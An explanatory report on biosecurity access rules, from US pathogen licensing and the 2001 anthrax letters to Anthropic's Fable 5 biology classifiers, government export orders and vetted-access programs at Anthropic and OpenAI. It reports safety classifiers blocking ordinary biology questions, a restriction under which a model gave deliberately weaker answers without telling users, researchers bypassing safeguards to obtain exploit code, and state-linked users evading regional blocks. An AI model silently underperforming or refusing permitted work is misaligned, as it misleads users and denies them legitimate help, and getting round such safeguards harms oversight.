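Dias and colleagues found that after 2002, American scientists published more with foreign colleagues on Ebola but less on anthrax. The decline was in anthrax work that did not use live, virulent bacteria, so the rules on handling such bacteria are a less obvious cause. In follow-up interviews, most researchers said their partnerships had survived but that sending samples abroad had become slow and tedious.

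Other countries' rules added to the delay. Hensley's laboratory had spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The sample was still at the German institute where the soldier had been taken.

In surveys from 2004 and 2005, over 20 percent of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate at home and abroad. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents considered the FBI check the most effective part of the rules. Scientists who had already left the field because of the rules may not have been asked.

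The law denies clearance to citizens of countries that the US government designates as sponsors of terrorism, whatever their individual records, unless they are permanent US residents. Applicants must also be in the United States when they apply. Applicants born abroad are automatically enrolled in a system that alerts the FBI when their details turn up in later immigration checks.

### The anthrax letters

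In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that at least 22 people fell ill and five of them died. The dead included two postal workers, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one mail center in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

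The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army institute where Hensley later worked as a division chief. By 2007 investigators had traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained as part of his job. He died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

A scientific committee that reviewed the FBI's laboratory work found that the genetic similarities were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently elsewhere. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* reported that an FBI team had recommended experiments on this question in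 2007, but nobody carried them out. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty, and the Justice Department's case also rested on other evidence, including his unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

The doubts about Ivins only partly weaken the case for an insider, because the spores very probably descended from a laboratory's stock, whoever mailed them. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and kept in laboratories afterwards. The Justice Department knows of no other natural outbreak of the strain. However, samples from an overseas site gave inconsistent signs of it, and the committee wanted them investigated further.

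### Why one check is not enough

At the Justice Department's request, a federal court later authorized a panel of mostly psychiatrists to study how Ivins had kept his access. The panel concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him when the institute hired him in 1980, according to CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press story from March 2011. He had given investigators the name of a psychiatrist who had treated him and had waived his medical privacy, but nobody interviewed her or read her records. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks. He could still use the Ames strain until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house.

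The panel judged Ivins in hindsight and assumed that the FBI had the right man. *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (Ryan, 2011) notes that the panel's chairman had also been an FBI consultant during the investigation. Psychiatric history is also a poor way to predict a very rare crime. Suppose that one of 9,000 approved scientists is planning an attack, and a screening test catches this person but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The test would put about 450 harmless people under suspicion.

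The failures at the institute are still informative. The military did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, so a person's circumstances could change over decades without a new background check. Ivins filled in a medical form every year but left out his psychiatric problems. Repeating a check adds little if it relies on the same person's word each time. His colleagues had better information, since many of them saw his condition deteriorate in his last months at work, but they did not report it.

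The program now monitors people after approving them. The FBI can receive automatic notice when an approved person is arrested. For Tier 1 agents, institutions must assess staff before giving them access and continue afterwards, brief them every year on how to recognize and report suspicious behavior, and limit who can enter outside normal hours. Arrest notices don't help with someone who has never been arrested, so the program still relies heavily on colleagues to report concerns. Morse notes that many scientists feared an accidental violation of the rules would damage their careers, which might make them hesitate to report at least their own mistakes.

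Detailed access records can also protect honest scientists. Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute, came under public suspicion in 2002, partly because he had been able to use the Ames strain there. The Department of Justice eventually ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held Ivins's flask.

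## Biology restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model's safety classifiers redirected most biology and chemistry questions, including some from high-school courses, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These restrictions were far broader than the US licensing rules for dangerous pathogens, which cover only several dozen agents.

### Why Anthropic blocked most of a field

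Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. At the launch, Anthropic said this might no longer be enough, because well-funded malicious groups might use the model for very dangerous research and the models had become better at practical scientific work. In August, Anthropic added that, according to US intelligence agencies, several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. Experts in such a program can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, so a filter for obvious weapons questions might not catch it.

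Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, did better than specialized protein models on a gene therapy task that Anthropic had not specifically trained them for. Doctors can use adeno-associated viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Developers of these therapies modify the virus and need to know whether its outer shell will still assemble. Anthropic had several AI models predict this for unpublished variants from the company Dyno Therapeutics.

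Anthropic acknowledged that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result does not show that the model could design a dangerous virus. But a gene therapy company needs the same skill that worried Anthropic.

The launch announcement also gave some idea of what biologists would lose when a question triggered the classifiers and an Opus model answered it instead. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, to those from Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's protein designers also reported that Mythos 5 made parts of their drug design work about ten times faster. These are the company's judgments of its own product, and outside laboratories might gain less.

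Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay Fable 5's release by weeks or months, so it launched the model with a block that it knew was too broad. This gave programmers and most other users the model sooner, while biologists had to wait.

### How a low average hid a near-total block

Anthropic reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure covered all users and all of Fable 5's new classifiers, including those for cybersecurity and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). The rate for biology sessions could therefore have been much higher. For example, if 30 of 1,000 sessions concern biology and the classifiers stop all 30, along with 10 on other subjects, they stop 100 percent of biology sessions but only 4 percent of sessions overall.

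*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by the pseudonymous tester seconds0, measured how often Fable 5's classifiers blocked harmless questions in each of eight subjects. The test used 15 multiple-choice questions per subject from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions for AI models. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36 percent. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions that Fable 5 blocked |
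|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes. Another asked how long the body takes to rebuild an energy store after intense exercise.

With only fifteen questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, so the test does not establish that the classifiers were stricter with school topics than with virology. The near-total block on school biology is less likely to be chance. If the classifiers had let through a quarter of such questions, the probability of 15 blocks out of 15 would have been only about 1 in 75. The overall figure of 36 percent is less informative because it depends on the mix of subjects. Without the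 mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions, it would have been 57 percent.

The test measured the classifiers at one moment. Anthropic can change them at any time, and exam questions differ from what people usually ask. But Anthropic confirmed the general pattern in August, when it wrote that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

Blocked users did not always get an answer even from the weaker model. In seconds0's test, run through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, each block produced an error message about a possible usage policy violation. A single error could halt a long job in which several AI agents work together. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

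Successful fallbacks could also confuse people testing Fable 5. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer itself, so testers had to search the log to find out which model had answered.

Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* includes a complaint from a researcher on genomic language models who would not even try Fable. The blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, accused Anthropic of "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering" in its approach to biology. The block annoyed people in the field, but these complaints do not measure how much useful work it prevented.

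Fable 5 showed a fallback notice when it redirected a biology question, so a scientist could check the answer more carefully or use another tool. It also had a restriction on advanced AI development, under which it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of the launch and contrasted this restriction with the open redirection of biology questions.

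### The order of June 12

Three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government intervened over cybersecurity, not biology. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Gizmodo reported that Amazon's chief executive told officials about the findings, including the Treasury secretary.

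On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order applied both inside and outside the United States and included the company's foreign employees. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

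The order went much further than the nationality rule for dangerous pathogens, which excludes citizens of a few designated countries. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, a British researcher in an American cancer laboratory would have lost access to the model, while an American colleague in the same laboratory would have kept it.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws. The company shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She thought the government's response was far out of line with the research, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the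 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the workaround gave an attacker little or no added capability. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a large stake in the result. It also reported that government testers examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that these safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

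The fix was a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, so programmers began to face some of the same inconvenience as biologists.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Other Mythos partners, in the US and abroad, waited while Anthropic continued to discuss their access with the government.

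Scientists therefore lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, even for work the biology classifiers had never affected, such as programming and data analysis. They could still use Anthropic's older models. Anthropic's approval would not have preserved their access, because the order also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. An expert quoted by Scientific American feared that the order would discourage people from relying on US companies and help Chinese developers capture the market.

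### Is this licensing?

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI models. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order does not authorize a mandatory license.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, argues that the government now licenses new AI models in practice. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. By Conner's account, the president now decides in effect what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Companies had just seen Anthropic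 lose its two best models in an evening, so they had good reason to comply with the government's requests as if they were orders.

According to an article in Just Security, the executive order created no mandatory licensing and could not lawfully have done so without authority from Congress. The article also predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits. That is a good answer to the claim that the order itself set up a licensing system, but Conner's argument is about what companies do under pressure. A court can rule only if someone sues. Anthropic negotiated instead and had its models back within three weeks, and Legion's suit was only days old when the government lifted the controls. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by cooperating than by suing, which would leave the practice untested in court.

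The arrangement lacks some things that a licensing system usually has, such as public rules. The rules for pathogen laboratories are public, but the administration's framework for AI models, reportedly finished in early August, was not published. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started using the model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, contrasted the classified threshold in the US framework with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators published legal powers to evaluate models. An August op-ed in Tech Policy Press proposed using a threshold such as computing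 power only as a first screen, alongside incident reports and tests for dangerous capabilities.

Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power over releases. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. They agree with the administration that some models may be too dangerous to release, but disagree about whether outsiders should be able to see and challenge the decision.

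### The August update

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology block. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content it should block, and describing harmless uses in detail. They took advice from experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data based on the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent.

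The update mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, explain biology to students and give health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

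Like the launch figure of 5 percent, the 85 percent is an average, and it may not reflect what happened to specialists because Anthropic did not break it down by type of user. If 85 of every 100 fallbacks had come from students and patients and 15 from virologists, the update could have helped every student and patient without changing anything for the virologists.

Anthropic also did not say in the announcement how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. It said it had verified that the classifier would still "generally" stop harmful and dual-use research requests, which could describe a wide range of miss rates. Of 1,000 dangerous requests, 100 would get through if the classifier stopped 90 percent, and one would if it stopped 99.9 percent.

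The drop in fallbacks does not establish that the classifier became more accurate, because a developer can also reduce fallbacks by making a classifier more lenient. Anthropic reported 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity with the later model Fable 5.1, and attributed this partly to allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, so part of the reduction came from looser rules rather than better classification.

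The biology retraining Anthropic described suggests a real gain in accuracy. Confirming it would require comparing miss rates before and after the update on the requests that could give the most uplift, since missing a textbook question does no harm. Anthropic may not want to publish these rates, because a high one would encourage attackers to keep trying. Outside testers could still check them confidentially and publish their conclusion.

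In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers and companies to join an access program within weeks. Enrollment had not yet opened when the company announced Fable 5.1, and professional biologists had to wait for their own exception, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

### The November pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) argued that developers' safeguards, and how they test them, determine whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage in which Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, and the pause would last until they improved.

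Anthropic now accepted a delay, whereas in June it had judged that releasing a model early justified using imprecise classifiers. It is unclear from the passage whether the classifiers fell short in biology, cybersecurity or both, or whether they missed too many dangerous requests or stopped too many harmless ones.

The essay also announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect models already on sale.

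Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. More safeguards staff could shorten the pause, though Amodei tied its end to the quality of the classifiers rather than a date.

During a pause on general release, Anthropic could still offer a new model to vetted scientists, much as it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April.

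## Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Fable sends professional biology questions to a weaker model because the answers could also help a weapons program. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an exception for scientists, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Participants get Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic calls more permissive for biology-related work. The other safeguards still apply. For example, the cybersecurity safeguards still block a participant's request for Mythos to break into a computer network.

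Before releasing Mythos 5.1 that month, Anthropic tested how far the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and the company ran automated tests. It also held a tabletop exercise that paired biologists with AI experts to test whether the models could match human specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but still fell short of the next risk level in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. It therefore kept the same restrictions on research biology, and users could get past them through the verification program.

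### Two kinds of grant

A standard grant covers a team, which must renew it every year. A high-risk grant covers a single project and comes up for renewal every six months. By comparison, laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens renew their federal registration every three years.

Short grant terms make sense because the models change quickly. The strongest model in the program was Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. On a protein design test, the older model scored 79.1 percent and the newer one 85.1 percent. If a grant carries over to new models, a team may soon have a more powerful tool than the one its reviewers had in mind, and a renewal gives Anthropic a chance to reconsider the team's access.

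Participants may use the models only for the purpose they declared, much as the pathogen rules require an institution to register for specific agents. Anthropic can also compare a participant's traffic with that purpose. If a team that applied to design antibodies starts asking about an unrelated toxin, the change stands out even if each question would look normal coming from a toxicologist.

The rule suits a drug company with a fixed plan better than an academic laboratory that follows up unexpected results. A broad declaration would let the laboratory explore freely but would also make unusual use harder to spot. The high-risk grant is narrower, which limits some of that freedom where a mistake could do the most damage.

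### Monitoring instead of blocking

The verification program replaces much of Fable's instant blocking with monitoring afterwards. This helps honest laboratories a lot, because a false alarm no longer halts a long job halfway through. But by the time anyone notices a dangerous request, the user already has the reply, and Anthropic can only refuse further help. The program therefore depends more on vetting than Fable does.

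Monitoring can also catch what a filter on single requests would miss, such as ten routine-looking questions that add up to a project the team never declared. This requires a record of the traffic, and Anthropic stores prompts and answers on Mythos models for 30 days by default. That is long enough to investigate a recent alarm but not to review a whole grant. When a high-risk project comes up for renewal after six months, Anthropic has only about the last month of traffic, plus anything it kept because of an earlier alarm.

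Companies may hesitate to leave questions about an unpatented drug on a supplier's servers for even a month. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes an alternative developed with more than 100 customers in healthcare and other industries. The customer keeps the data in cloud storage that it controls, and automated safety checks run there. By default, the customer's own staff carry out any human review. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases starting in fall 2026. In the meantime, eligible cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data can keep those agreements when using Mythos 5.2. The document mentions no such arrangement for life scientists.

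Customers also help handle alarms under the verification program. Anthropic first contacts the customer's administrator, who can quickly find out whether a colleague sent an unusual request. This helps when an outsider has stolen a password. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

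An administrator can help much less if the institution itself is hiding something. A warning would alert the people under suspicion, and a review by the customer's staff would leave the institution in charge of the evidence. Contacting the administrator first is reasonable only if Anthropic has already established that the institution is trustworthy.

### Who can take part

The program was initially invitation-only for selected US organizations, according to R&D World. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by August 27, in partnership with the US government. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic limited the model to US organizations and said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

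When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it opened the program to applications from life sciences researchers seeking advanced capabilities. The invitation does not mention nationality, so a laboratory in Brazil or Kenya cannot tell from it whether the earlier limit still applies. The US government's part in the program may also matter, because the government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's two best models in June.

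It is unclear whether researchers without an institution qualify. In September Anthropic described access to Mythos as open to vetted "individuals and organizations", but its page for Mythos 5.2 refers to vetted life scientists in one place and to vetted organizations in others. The program is designed for life sciences professionals, not patients. A patient with a rare disease who wants to explore possible treatments can ask Fable about symptoms and test results, but not about designing a molecule.

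Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security specialists has three tiers and has reached further abroad than its biology program. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the tiers on October 6, and *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists them as Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. They replaced an earlier version of the program and Project Glasswing, which had given Mythos to organizations that secure critical software. All three tiers include the same models, so they presumably differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, while the biology program distinguishes between a team's general work and a single high-risk project. *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (LeMagIT, 2026) says that specialists accept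 closer monitoring in return for Claude without its filters, though Anthropic promises only reduced blocking. Project Glasswing had already expanded to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, whereas the biology program began with only US organizations.

### What the exception adds

Anthropic's published test results show roughly what a scientist gains from approval. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. Opus 5.5 represents the weaker line of models that biologists use without approval.

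| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
| Design of new protein binders (24 hours) | Not published | 85.1% | 82.6% without safeguards |

On the research tasks, Mythos beat Fable by only 0.7 points. This gap could easily be noise, since Anthropic gave a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on the same test for the models it released in September. The safeguards also probably affected few of the tasks, so the small gap doesn't show that approval has little value. If an Opus model took over whenever the safeguards intervened, and the blocked tasks were about as hard as the rest, Fable would lose about 17 successes per 100 blocked tasks, the difference between 75.3 and 58.7. A loss of 0.7 points would then mean that the safeguards had intervened in about 4 percent of the tasks.

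How much a scientist would gain from switching to Mythos depends on how much of their work Fable blocks. A chemist blocked on a tenth of tasks would gain less than 2 points on average. A virologist blocked on every task would gain the full 17 points and have about 40 percent fewer failed tasks. These estimates assume that the test resembles the scientist's work, which is doubtful for a virologist if so few of the test's tasks involve restricted biology.

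The protein design test is closer to the work the program gives access to. Binders are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, and many medicines work this way. Mythos 5.2 scored only 2.5 points higher than Opus 5.5, but Anthropic tested Opus without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, so the table does not show what an unapproved biologist can do. If those safeguards stop much of this work, approval could improve a biologist's results by far more than 2.5 points, and most of the benefit would come from looser safeguards rather than a better model. A laboratory might then do nearly as well with the program's version of Opus as with Mythos.

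Part of the advantage also fades quickly. Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, scored 52.6 percent on the research tasks, and Opus 5.5, available by early October, scored 58.7 percent. In protein design, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1. These differences are small, and the safeguards probably lowered Fable's score, but within weeks the weaker line had roughly caught up with the previous version of the stronger one. For some tasks, then, approval may mostly give scientists the capability a little earlier.

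The same progress weakens one argument for the fallback. Anthropic said in August that it sent blocked questions to Opus 5 because that model could give a malicious user less help with biology. As Opus models improve, the fallback relies more on their own safeguards to prevent misuse.

### What the scores leave out

Test scores do not reflect the cost of the other tools a scientist needs. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) explains that in an earlier protein design demonstration, the company let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing per target, more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford. An approved university laboratory with a small budget would not have got the same results.

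Anthropic has since used an internal model to speed up more than 30 open-source biology models about fourfold on average, and is publishing the improved code. If computing costs fell in proportion, a $10,000 job would cost about $2,500. Unapproved scientists can also use this code, so they can get some of the benefit of a restricted capability without having access to it.

Anthropic sent protein designs by Mythos 5.1 for 12 targets to two outside organizations, which found that nearly half of the designs bound to their targets. Anthropic puts the typical rate in the field at 10 to 15 percent. To get 20 designs that bind, a laboratory would need to make and test about 40 at Mythos's rate, compared with 130 to 200 at the typical rate. The experiment is stronger evidence of practical value than a benchmark score, because a protein that looks good on a computer may not work in a test tube.

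The experiment did not compare Mythos with Opus under the same conditions, so it does not show that the exception alone caused the difference. Anthropic also reported that its designs for three targets bound ten times more tightly than the best entries in public competitions. For one target, it compared its designs only with entries aimed at the same part of the target. An outside designer had aimed at another part and produced a binder about as good as Claude's best.

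Attaching to a target is only the first step in developing many drugs. A binder can still be toxic, break down too fast or have no effect on the disease, and trials take years whichever model designed it. None of the published scores measures how much sooner a patient would get a treatment.

The scores also do not account for what scientists could use instead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1 percent on the research tasks, well above Opus 5.5. A biologist whom Anthropic turns down may therefore lose less than the comparison with Opus suggests, provided GPT-6 Astra answers the question.

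### The September threat report

Shortly after the first scientists joined the program, Anthropic published a threat report about people it was trying to keep out. The September 10 report covered misuse that the company had found and disrupted between December and August. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

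In two of the five cases, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. In this research, scientists enhance a pathogen in the laboratory to understand it better and judge whether it could start a pandemic. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* describes all five cases as suspected gain-of-function attempts.

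Neither account shows that anyone was building a weapon. Gain-of-function research is dangerous whoever does it, but a public health institute and a weapons program could ask for the same help with it. The report acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, especially when skilled people hide their motives.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, the users tried to avoid identification and get around regional blocks by using covert accounts and US proxies, which can make foreign traffic look American. A company has good reason to close an account for concealment, since it breaks the rules whatever the user's purpose. But concealment is weaker evidence of a weapons program, because a scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, even to study a vaccine.

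Suppose 1,000 scientists in blocked countries use Claude and ten of them work on weapons. If all 1,000 use a proxy, the chance that any one proxy user works on weapons is still 1 percent. If all ten weapons scientists and 90 of the others also lie about their employer, the chance among those who lie is 10 percent. Concealment is therefore more informative when it goes beyond what a user needs to get past the regional block, but even then most of the people hiding something could be harmless.

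Anthropic believed the five cases revealed serious dual-use research with links to states of concern, whose people routinely get around its controls. It did not read them as a sign that Claude was about to help anyone carry out a biological attack. The evidence of evasion supports Anthropic's claim about who is using the model better than it would support a claim about weapons. The cases cannot show how common the problem is, because Anthropic could count only the users it caught and may have missed those best at hiding.

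The report also argued that developers need account and institutional information to verify users, and must keep data to detect misuse. These are the main features of the verification program, so Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion. The conclusion is still reasonable, because the wording of a request could not show what these users intended. A check of only where traffic comes from would also fail if a user connected through a US proxy. A check that confirms with a known institution that the applicant works there would be harder to fool.

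Such checks work best against impostors. A state-run institute with real laboratories, published papers and staff who use their real identities could pass them. Limiting the program to US organizations keeps most such institutes from applying openly, but it also excludes every honest foreign laboratory.

The experts Bettelheim and Owens cite responded mainly to the wider danger, not to the five cases. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that the country's most powerful models undergo review for the gravest national security risks. Such a review could establish how dangerous a model is, but someone would still have to decide which scientists may use it.

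The Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy group, surveyed more than 100 national security experts that month. Seventy percent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. The researchers in the two gain-of-function cases presumably already had considerable skill. Vetting can exclude an unskilled person with no institution fairly easily, but it has more trouble excluding a trained virologist whose employer vouches for them.

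Other experts prefer systems built for one research purpose, such as Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, to general agents that plan and act on their own. With such systems, some biologists might not need an exception. But Mythos 5.1 designed its binders by running open-source protein tools, so scientists who have only the specialized tools must do the agent's planning themselves.

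## OpenAI's access programs for biology

Anthropic gives approved scientists the same underlying model as everyone else, with looser safeguards. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on its main models for approved organizations, but it has also trained GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life scientists that it does not offer to the general public.

### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-Rosalind

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for models that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI applied stronger safeguards because of the rating.

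OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, and set up the Life Science Research Special Access Program for them. Institutions apply through their OpenAI account representative, so a researcher whose employer is not a customer has no representative to apply through.

GPT-Rosalind followed on April 16, 2026, at first only for business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the early users. It also describes a test with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied unpublished RNA sequences and 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts at predicting what sequences do, and around the 84th at generating new ones.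 Scientists who rely on a single answer should expect weaker performance than these best-of-ten results.

Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had yet passed phase 3 trials. It also reported that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI.

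OpenAI released a new version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, in June. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI started from its main model, GPT-5.5, and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It also left out the automated monitors that block risky answers in real time on its main models. The new model should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone build a weapon, but OpenAI relies primarily on choosing which customers can use it. It then monitors their use and can narrow or revoke access.

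Without real-time blocking, safety depends heavily on the model's own refusals, which can weaken from one version to the next without the developer noticing. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested an early version of OpenAI's current flagship model with the blocking system switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the blocking system would have covered the gap. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 launched without real-time blocking, so a similar lapse in its refusals would have left only vetting and later monitoring.

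The specialized training made GPT‑Rosalind only slightly better than GPT-5.5 on most of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports scores of 27.5 percent against 25.1 percent in medicinal chemistry and 21.6 percent against 20.4 percent in genomics. The gain was larger, 63.2 percent against 55.8 percent, on questions about real laboratory protocols. GPT‑Rosalind did worse than GPT-5.5 on a troubleshooting test in virology, which OpenAI had not specifically trained it in. The main benefit for many approved customers was therefore probably fewer refusals rather than better answers.

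### Rosalind Biodefense

In late May 2026 OpenAI started Rosalind Biodefense, a program that selects applicants mainly by what they want to build. It gives free use of GPT-Rosalind to teams working on defenses against epidemics and biological attacks, such as early detection, outbreak modeling and vaccines. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated groups and small to midsized companies worldwide to apply. Applicants have to explain how they will share their results, and OpenAI favors those with a clear plan. To pass the review, they also have to answer questions about biosecurity and access controls.

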